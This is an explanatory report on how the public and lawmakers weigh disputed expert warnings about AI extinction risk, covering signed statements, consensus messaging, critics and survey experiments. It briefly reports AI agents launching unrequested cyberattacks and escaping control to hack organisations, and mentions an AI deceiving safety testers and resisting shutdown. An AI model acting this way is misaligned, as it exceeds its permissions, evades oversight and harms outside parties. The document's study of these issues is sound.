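# How the public and policymakers respond to expert warnings about AI risk when those warnings are disputed

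## Expert warnings about AI risk and how responses to them are studied

Since 2023, many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. Parts of the industry and officials in the US government reject those warnings or call them exaggerated. Most members of the public and most lawmakers cannot check the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Psychologists and political scientists study how people make that decision, mainly through surveys and survey experiments, and take much of their theory from older disputes over climate change, vaccines and tobacco.

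### What the warnings claim

Warnings about AI often concern different risks. One is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act on aims nobody gave them and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described one way this could happen in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that this could move faster than people can understand the results. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

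Loss of control could lead to human *extinction*, but it could also be a catastrophe that humanity survives. *Existential risk* covers both extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a world where people survive but never regain control. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, described something close to this when he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

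In *catastrophic misuse*, an AI does what its user asks, and the user wants to cause large-scale harm, for example by making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid.

*Immediate harms* are those AI already causes or could soon cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfake pornography, lost jobs and harm to children. Critics of the extinction warnings often say that talk of doomsday draws attention away from these harms and suits the technology companies. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They also found that the public distinguishes between the two kinds of risk. In a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, existential and immediate risks fell into separate groups.

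### The public statements and who signed them

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories at launch. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed. In the same release, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as risks to deal with at once, so the organisers were not asking anyone to choose between present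 and future harms.

The sentence won broad support partly because it gives no probability, date or policy. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it, and so could one who puts it at one in two. The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, so that each worried researcher would know that the others were worried and that they knew the same about their colleagues. The published list divides signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Amodei is in the first group. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is in the second, with a climate scientist and a member of Congress. Anyone who reports what "the experts" think also has to decide who counts as an expert.

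In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later-dated version of the institute's announcement, defines superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The signatories also included five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The preamble, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi), lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost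 freedoms to extinction.

Under this text, expert disagreement keeps the ban in force, and developers have to produce the consensus needed to lift it. This is unusual because in most disputes over science, people who oppose regulation cite disagreement as a reason to wait. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the text, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

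The number of signatures grew quickly. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that more than 800 leading figures had signed on the day of release, 22 October. The Future of Life Institute's count had passed 15,000 that evening, and a later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety put the total above 50,000. The institute had invited anyone to sign, so the later totals are some evidence of public enthusiasm but very little evidence of expert opinion.

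Two more warnings followed in 2026, both from inside the companies. In July, employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not yet ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and, this time, the chief scientist of Meta. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reported that the post drew some 24 million views within two days. Amodei published his essay that weekend and asked for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement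 on safety* (2026).

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) describes how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. This put him at odds with his own chief scientist, who was a signatory. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning.

### The terms of the dispute

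A *consensus message* tells an audience how many experts agree on a claim, as in the classic example "97% of climate scientists agree" that people are warming the planet. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a similar figure for AI: more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A list of signatures can't support such a message because it doesn't show what share of experts agree. Three hundred signatories could be most of a field or a small fraction of it, and the list doesn't show how many people declined to sign or never heard of it. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, therefore went beyond what his signatures could support when he said in the institute's 2025 announcement that "experts want to ban it".

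A *counter-message* is any message that disputes a warning or plays it down, whether the message is true, false or a matter of opinion. An example of opinion is President Trump's remark in September 2026 that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, reported in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

*Misinformation* is a claim that the record shows to be false or misleading. For example, the claim that no head of a major AI company signed the 2023 extinction statement is false, regardless of who makes it or why, because three of them are on the public list of signatories. The same claim becomes *disinformation* if the writer had read the list and wanted to deceive. Outsiders can usually establish misinformation much more easily than disinformation, because disinformation depends on what the writer knew and intended.

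*Inoculation*, a term borrowed from medicine, means warning people that a misleading argument is coming and refuting a weak version of it, so that they have an answer ready when they meet the full version. For example, a campaigner might say, "You may soon hear that only outsiders worry about AI. In fact the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a warning about extinction." *Prebunking* is the practical use of inoculation, for instance in short videos or advertisements.

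None of these terms fits a sincere forecast that experts dispute. Amodei's window of six to twelve months for a dangerous swarm ends in September 2027, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before then. Even afterwards the matter may stay unsettled, because he said only that such a swarm could exist. If someone gives an event a 5 percent chance and it doesn't happen, that is little evidence that they were wrong. The claim that the danger is exaggerated is also a judgement about an open question, and a person can hold it honestly.

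Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Nobody can check whether that number is right, but anyone can check whether the researchers gave it, so a writer who turned it into "most AI researchers expect extinction" would be spreading misinformation in favour of the warnings. Tegmark came close to this in the same announcement when he said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found 5 percent in favour of the unregulated status quo. He seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent of the race, though some of them may have wanted only some regulation.

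This report uses "misinformation" only for claims that the record contradicts, not for forecasts or opinions that are still open. The distinction matters because inoculation makes sense against a claim already known to be wrong, but using it against an opinion that may turn out to be right amounts to presenting one's own argument first.

### How to read a survey experiment

An ordinary poll might find that people who have heard the warnings worry more about AI, but it can't show that the warnings caused the worry, since anxious people may simply read more about the subject. In a *survey experiment*, which avoids this problem, researchers recruit a sample, randomly assign each person to see one message or another, and then ask everyone the same questions. A *control group* sees no message or reads something unrelated. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics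 and temperament, apart from small chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can conclude that the message caused the difference.

In a hypothetical experiment with 2,000 adults, half read nothing and the other half read that most AI researchers want to slow AI development. Everyone then says whether they would support a law to slow it and rates their worry from 0 to 100.

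In the control group 50 percent support the law, and in the message group 54 percent do. The effect is four *percentage points*. (It is not "4 percent": going from 50 to 54 is a rise of 8 percent, and news reports muddle the two all the time.)

Average worry also goes from 50 to 54. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much people differ from one another to begin with, and the *standard deviation* measures that: roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average. If it is 20 here, then the effect is

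$$\frac{54 - 50}{20} = 0.2 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

Researchers like to measure effects in standard deviations because they can then compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a five-point one. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person who read the message is more worried than about 58 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

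Worry and support for the law both rose by four points, but with different margins of error. With a thousand people in each group, the 95 percent margin on support is about 4.4 points either way, so the true effect might be a little below zero or as high as eight. The margin on worry is less than two points. The researchers could therefore say with some confidence that the message raised worry, but not that it raised support for the law.

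Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, others five about immediate harms, and others five about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 percent of the scale's range. The increase in the third experiment was 0.25 points. On a ten-point version of the question, however, the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

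The results on distraction are a good argument for repeating experiments. In the second study, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. That result alone would have given the critics some support. The third and larger study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

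Each participant saw one kind of headline and no rebuttal to it. Outside a survey, people also hear rebuttals to a warning and arguments about who funded those rebuttals.

### What divides the two sides

Some people think the public should hear how far AI experts agree, and others think this would mislead people or backfire. Much of the disagreement is factual. The two sides differ on whether AI experts agree at all, and about what. Signatures cannot settle this, though surveys of experts might. They also differ on whether telling people about expert agreement persuades anyone. The gateway belief model, a theory from research on climate opinion, predicts that a higher estimate of expert agreement will change people's own beliefs and worry, and then their support for action. A message that persuades on its own may still lose its effect once people hear a rebuttal, and industry campaigns have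 made rebuttals easy to find. Trust also matters, because a chief executive who calls his own product dangerous can seem candid to one listener and seem to be promoting it to another. If public opinion does shift, it is unclear whether lawmakers will notice or will listen to the companies and the White House instead.

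## The case for telling people that experts see AI as dangerous

People who want to publicise expert agreement about AI usually start with the example of climate science, where fossil fuel groups were telling the public that scientists disagreed long before anyone had counted how many did. Seth Baum, who runs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied that lesson to AI in two 2018 papers, five years before the extinction statement.

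### The tobacco strategy

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) asked whether AI companies might copy the tobacco industry's way of fighting regulation. In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), they decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. A company that does this only has to keep the question looking open, not prove its product safe, because lawmakers hesitate to regulate while scientists seem to disagree.

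Baum called this *politicised scepticism*, meaning doubt that people voice in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject. He distinguished it from honest doubt, which he thought science needed, and he took no side on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. But he thought the strategy might work even better for AI than it had for tobacco. One reason was that nobody can run an experiment on a technology that does not exist yet. Many computer scientists were also already sceptical, partly because earlier hype had ended in "AI winters" when funding dried up, so a company would not need to pay people to express doubt. And the people who understood the technology best were the ones building it, which Baum compared to having the agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer.

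In 2018 Baum found only hints of the strategy among AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet had voiced scepticism, but nobody was paying for advertising campaigns. Silicon Valley now backs super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, that want as few restrictions on AI as possible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This confirms only part of Baum's prediction, since a lobby can oppose a law because of its cost without disputing what scientists believe.

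Baum was at least partly wrong to expect that insiders' interests would keep producing persuasive sceptics among them. Many employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research, and Zeteo reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation in September prompted further warnings from people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

He had also allowed for a different strategy, in which companies voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks they did this. His evidence is mostly timing. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives began to warn about the end of civilisation. Within months the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had repeated their words and praised the industry's voluntary rules. But events would have looked much the same if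 the executives were sincerely afraid, and he cites no document showing what they intended.

He also gives an example that fits Baum's original prediction better. In a March 2026 trial, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Google owns both YouTube and DeepMind, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement. So the same corporate group can ask for more research on a present harm while one of its leaders warns of a future catastrophe.

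### The argument in steps

The case for consensus messages comes mainly from research on climate opinion, and Cook, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *The Consensus Handbook*, give a full version of it. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. Laypeople cannot judge the technical case, so they rely on experts.
2. If they doubt that experts agree, they support action less.
3. Opponents of action know this, so they attack the agreement.
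4. Advocates should therefore publicise the agreement early and prepare people for the attacks.

That people rely on experts is an empirical claim, and few would dispute it. Whether they are right to do so is a separate question. Cook and colleagues point out that nobody has time to research every issue, and they cite Condorcet's jury theorem in support of trusting a majority of experts. Suppose each of $n$ experts, where $n$ is odd, independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

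$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each expert independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of 11 experts is right 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98 percent of the time. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority of 101 is right just 2 percent of the time. There is no track record of AI catastrophes to show whether AI researchers are right more than half the time. Their judgments are also not very independent, since many of them read the same papers and work for the same few companies.

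Survey experiments can test whether doubt about expert agreement weakens support for action. When Cook and colleagues wrote, Americans thought on average that 67 percent of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, while the true figure was about 97 percent. Only 13 percent of Americans knew that it was above 90 percent. *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains that correcting the estimate helps because people bring their own views into line with what they think is widely accepted. Several experiments on climate messages support this. For AI, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that consensus messages raised support for the technology, so people promoting AI can use the same method.

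The evidence that opponents attack expert agreement comes from the history of climate change. In 1991 the Western Fuels Association spent more than half a million dollars on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The Republican strategist Frank Luntz later advised politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". He had found in market research that voters would change their minds if they thought the science was settled. This is good evidence that opponents believed public opinion depended on whether the science seemed settled, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were right. It is only a prediction that opponents will attack expert agreement about AI in the same way.

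The last step is a recommendation, so no experiment alone can establish it. It depends on the claims before it, on a judgement that action is desirable, and on whether experts do in fact agree. Research on memory provides the reason for acting early. In one set of experiments, people read a story in which a fire was attributed to volatile chemicals, and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction when asked, but still named the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. If corrections work that badly, it makes sense to inform people before they hear the false claim.

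### What Baum proposed

Baum's second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), builds on this research. Because corrections so often fail, he prioritized preventing misinformation, and his first suggestion was to educate people with prominent voices.

Baum compared most AI researchers to television weather forecasters. Forecasters are many viewers' main source of environmental science, but they are experts in weather over a few days, not climate over decades. As a group they had also been more sceptical of global warming than most other earth scientists, so climate researchers ran short courses for them. In his view, most AI researchers worked on systems for narrow tasks, yet journalists asked them about superintelligence because it sounded like their field.

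A later survey fits the comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who read about safety. The second possibility is a bigger problem for AI than for climate science, because few people had to believe in global warming before they began studying the climate. The comparison is also weaker than it used to be, because leading companies now build general-purpose systems and many more researchers therefore work on the technology in question. But researchers can know how to build it without having studied its risks.

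Advocates are now also courting online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose participants included former climate activists and a creator who had recently switched from making videos about books. During the program, 60 percent of what they made had to be about AI's effects on society, from automation to catastrophe. This may reach people who would never read a scientific report, but opponents can fairly point out that the fellowship required the creators to cover the subject.

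Baum suggested that people who would not be educated should face damage to their reputations. His example was the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that as far as he knew there were "no projects to build an AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Baum's own survey had counted 45, including one at Pinker's university. Baum cited an experiment in which researchers sent some US state legislators letters about the damage a fact-checker could do to their reputations, and those legislators then made fewer false statements. But he also warned that public criticism can make AI developers less willing to listen, and that professional contrarians may enjoy it.

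The method works best on claims like Pinker's, which anyone could check. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) used a much broader label, "denier", after a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control and hacked other organisations. The label is fair for someone who says those incidents never happened, but unfair to someone who accepts that they all happened and still thinks extinction is unlikely.

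Baum also worried about *false balance*, in which journalists give equal time to two sides with unequal evidence, leading viewers to think experts are evenly split. He proposed offering the press a real dispute instead, such as how far governments should regulate AI or what values designers should give it. For this to help, editors need to know which questions experts have settled. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. An editor who trusted that report and tried to avoid false balance would give less time to people who say extinction is near.

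Baum's most unusual suggestion was to tolerate some corporate self-praise. An oil company that advertises the solar panels on its headquarters flatters itself, but viewers may also learn from the advertisement the fact that people are warming the planet. An AI company might likewise exaggerate its safety work while describing the risks of superintelligence accurately. Baum hoped that public demand for accurate messages would push companies to provide them, though he knew that the self-praise could also help bad companies avoid blame.

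Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is. This self-praise can make the accurate part of the warnings harder to believe. Coxon seems to have expected such doubt, because he wrote in his resignation thread that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt".

### The missing consensus

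Baum himself pointed out the biggest difficulty for the argument. In 2018 he wrote that there was "rather little consensus" about superintelligence, so nobody needed to spread false claims about it. Experts disagreed about whether superintelligence was possible and when it might arrive. He therefore wanted them to work towards agreement before publicising it, starting with easy facts such as the existence of projects to build AGI.

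Baum complicated matters by counting some unresolved claims as misinformation. In one of his examples, about safety tests, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an AI could trick its testers into thinking it was safe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected testers to catch a dangerous system before it learned to deceive them. Only one of them can be right about any given system, so Baum said the other view would qualify as misinformation. But nobody yet knew which view was wrong, so nobody could warn the public about it. Baum accepted that such claims needed more research before anyone tried to correct them.

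Later advocates of this approach have mostly tried to build the expert agreement it lacks. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. IPCC authors reach agreement through reasoned argument instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they report the uncertainty on a fixed scale and attach dissenting comments. Bommasani proposes a standing working group, public debates, and surveys of researchers before and after each debate. He suggests starting with which safety tests to trust and how to decide which models a law should cover. He concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, and that seeking consensus can push extreme possibilities out of a report.

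Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is more hopeful about the large risks. She notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and that something like a scientific consensus took roughly another eighty years to form. Researchers will not have that long with AI, but new evidence about AI arrives much faster than new evidence about the climate. She thinks they could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards before it is too late.

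Experts have so far agreed mainly on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Its priorities include ways to detect and prevent loss of control of AI. It gives no probability of catastrophe and is explicitly not a policy document. One could honestly tell people, based on this document, that experts from rival companies and countries want more research on losing control of AI. That is worth telling them, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that experts expect a disaster.

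Experts are also divided over what to worry about most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent of them picked. An even spread would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the choices cluster somewhat, but no risk came close to a majority. These answers show which risks experts put first, not how dangerous they think AI is overall.

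Some campaigners quote famous people instead of citing a measure of expert agreement. ControlAI campaigns on extinction risk, and its guide for supporters, *Talking to friends and the public*, suggests quoting industry leaders and scientific authorities. Its examples include Sam Altman's remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. It is striking that chief executives say this about their own industry, but a listener can't learn from these quotes what other experts think.

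Some people who take the risks seriously also doubt the value of consensus messages. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls spending years telling people that 97 percent of scientists agreed, which did little to connect the problem with their daily lives. The campaigner also recalls relying on fear, which often left people feeling helpless. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a similar case from psychology, arguing that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own experience. Both objections apply mainly to messages about extinction. A consensus message could instead be about cyberattacks or lost jobs, if experts agreed about those.

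## The case against relying on expert agreement

People who object to consensus messages about AI also disagree widely with one another. The computer scientist Andrew Ng fears that warnings about AI will lead to harmful regulation. The linguist Emily Bender thinks the same warnings hide the damage that AI companies already do. Other critics may accept that AI is dangerous, but they dislike persuading people by counting experts.

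### Critics who think the warnings are wrong

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) writes that he respects people who sincerely believe AI may cause human extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI, and to the lobbyists, politicians and companies that then spread those messages. A message that tests well may still be true, so testing alone is no reason to disbelieve it. But Ng suggests a sensible check on whether a group's position stays consistent or changes with whatever worries the public at the moment. If campaigners drop extinction and take up data centres because of a poll, people have some reason to doubt their sincerity, but they would still have to look at the figures on data centres.

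Ng mainly argues that exaggerated fear is itself harmful. He says that oil companies spent years making people afraid of nuclear energy, that countries then built fewer reactors and burned more fossil fuel, and that the air pollution caused millions of early deaths. He worries that a bad law in even one US state could hold back AI everywhere, so he supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

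The nuclear power example shows that a false alarm can lead to deaths. But too little alarm about tobacco also led to deaths, and Ng gives no reason to expect AI to turn out more like nuclear power than tobacco. Researchers could compare deaths from nuclear and coal plants because both had run for decades, while advanced AI has no such record.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and, like Hinton and Bengio, a Turing Award winner, also thinks the warnings hurt people. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction, though he gave no figure beyond "a small proportion". In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he said that most people, unlike engineers, cannot picture a technical fix, so fear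 leaves them feeling powerless. If he is right, people should give warnings more carefully, but the warnings could still be true.

LeCun thinks the warnings are false because today's systems reason poorly and AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. That history is a good reason to distrust anyone's predicted dates for human-level AI, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since some kinds of damage don't require AI that capable. He spoke to Axios in May 2026, before that summer's hacking by escaped AI agents.

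LeCun also told people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. This is fair, but he has a financial interest too. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building systems to overcome the limits he sees in today's models, so he gains if investors see those limits as well. A listener who ignored everyone with money at stake would have to rely mostly on academics, who are also divided.

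The investor Marc Andreessen made a more elaborate argument about motives in a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. He borrowed an idea economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks sincere believers in AI risk are the Baptists, and companies hoping for rules that keep out competitors are the bootleggers. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the biggest banks grew even larger.

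Andreessen points out that the Baptists can be right and still end up helping the bootleggers, so he needs separate arguments that AI won't kill everyone. One of the two he gives is that AI is mathematics and code, so it isn't alive and can't want anything. But a chess program plays to win without being alive. Loss of control only requires a system that works towards a result its users didn't choose, as the swarm of agents in Amodei's essay did.

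He also argues that believers in AI risk offer no testable hypothesis. Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction itself, but they can test some of the steps that might lead to it, such as whether an agent will break out of a restricted computer environment or resist being switched off.

David Sacks, another technology investor, spent a year as President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his science council (Basu 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). In an October 2025 post, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means an industry shaping the rules to suit itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder,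 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains how regulatory capture could happen without anyone planning it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process would require, and start-ups don't. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a good reply to the claim that regulation would ruin the AI industry, but an industry can thrive while its smaller companies disappear. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by exempting small developers.

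Sacks also disputes the risk. Fortune (2025) reported his view that many companies, open-source models and specialised products would keep any single superintelligence from capturing all the value. Competition may well stop one company from gaining too much power, but it protects less against misuse, because it gives more people access to capable systems. It also gives companies a reason to hurry.

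In a June 2026 interview, Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks called AI "the new climate change", meaning a supposed catastrophe with very little evidence behind it. The comparison is odd, given how strongly climate scientists agree. He also said he was open to evidence, and he described Anthropic's Mythos model as being "at the level of a cyber weapon". So he accepts at least one serious risk, but he rejects the idea of imminent catastrophe and strict regulation in response to it, because he thinks China is only six to nine months behind. He had not changed his mind by September, when he said "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

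### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Critics on the other side want more regulation of AI companies and think extinction warnings get in the way. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (August 2023), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination as harms that AI was already causing. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her comment that companies say "look over here" to keep people from noticing environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

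The best-known version of this argument is Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also objected that executives and technologists from similar backgrounds were dominating the conversation.

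Sacks and the editors both believe the warnings serve the companies, but they disagree about how the warnings affect regulation. Sacks holds Anthropic's warnings "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation, while the editors expected doomsday talk to make regulation less likely.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that the timing of the CEOs' warnings is convenient for them, whatever they believe. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard also mentions that AI shares had fallen around that time, which doesn't fit well with the idea that talk of extinction attracts investors.

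*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. But an executive might expect the danger to arrive some years later, or might think that stopping alone would only let rivals overtake the company. Employees who signed the July 2026 letter seem to have had the second problem in mind, since they asked for an international effort.

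The most careful version of the charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, the group where Kayser-Bril works. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. A longtermist may multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. The result is so large that no present harm, even a violation of someone's basic rights, can outweigh it.

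They also question the probabilities that experts give. We can check the probability that a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but polls of AI scientists about unprecedented events collect only personal judgments. This is a serious difficulty for any consensus message that quotes a probability. Loi and colleagues also suspect that forecasters favour dangers with a short, simple chain of causes. In a longer chain, a government that violates human rights might weaken democracy, which might then lead the country to fail to cooperate with others against a catastrophe. They think this is about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they admit that research would have to establish how common the bias is.

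#### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about existential risk from AI make the public care less about its immediate harms. They preregistered 69 hypotheses across three experiments, recording their predictions before collecting data so they couldn't choose them later to fit the results. They recruited participants on the online platform Prolific and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

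Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about but not in how it was written. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. The researchers realised that this question might mix up likelihood with severity, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all of these questions.

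The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines, in points on each scale. The figures in brackets are P values, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
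| The same, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

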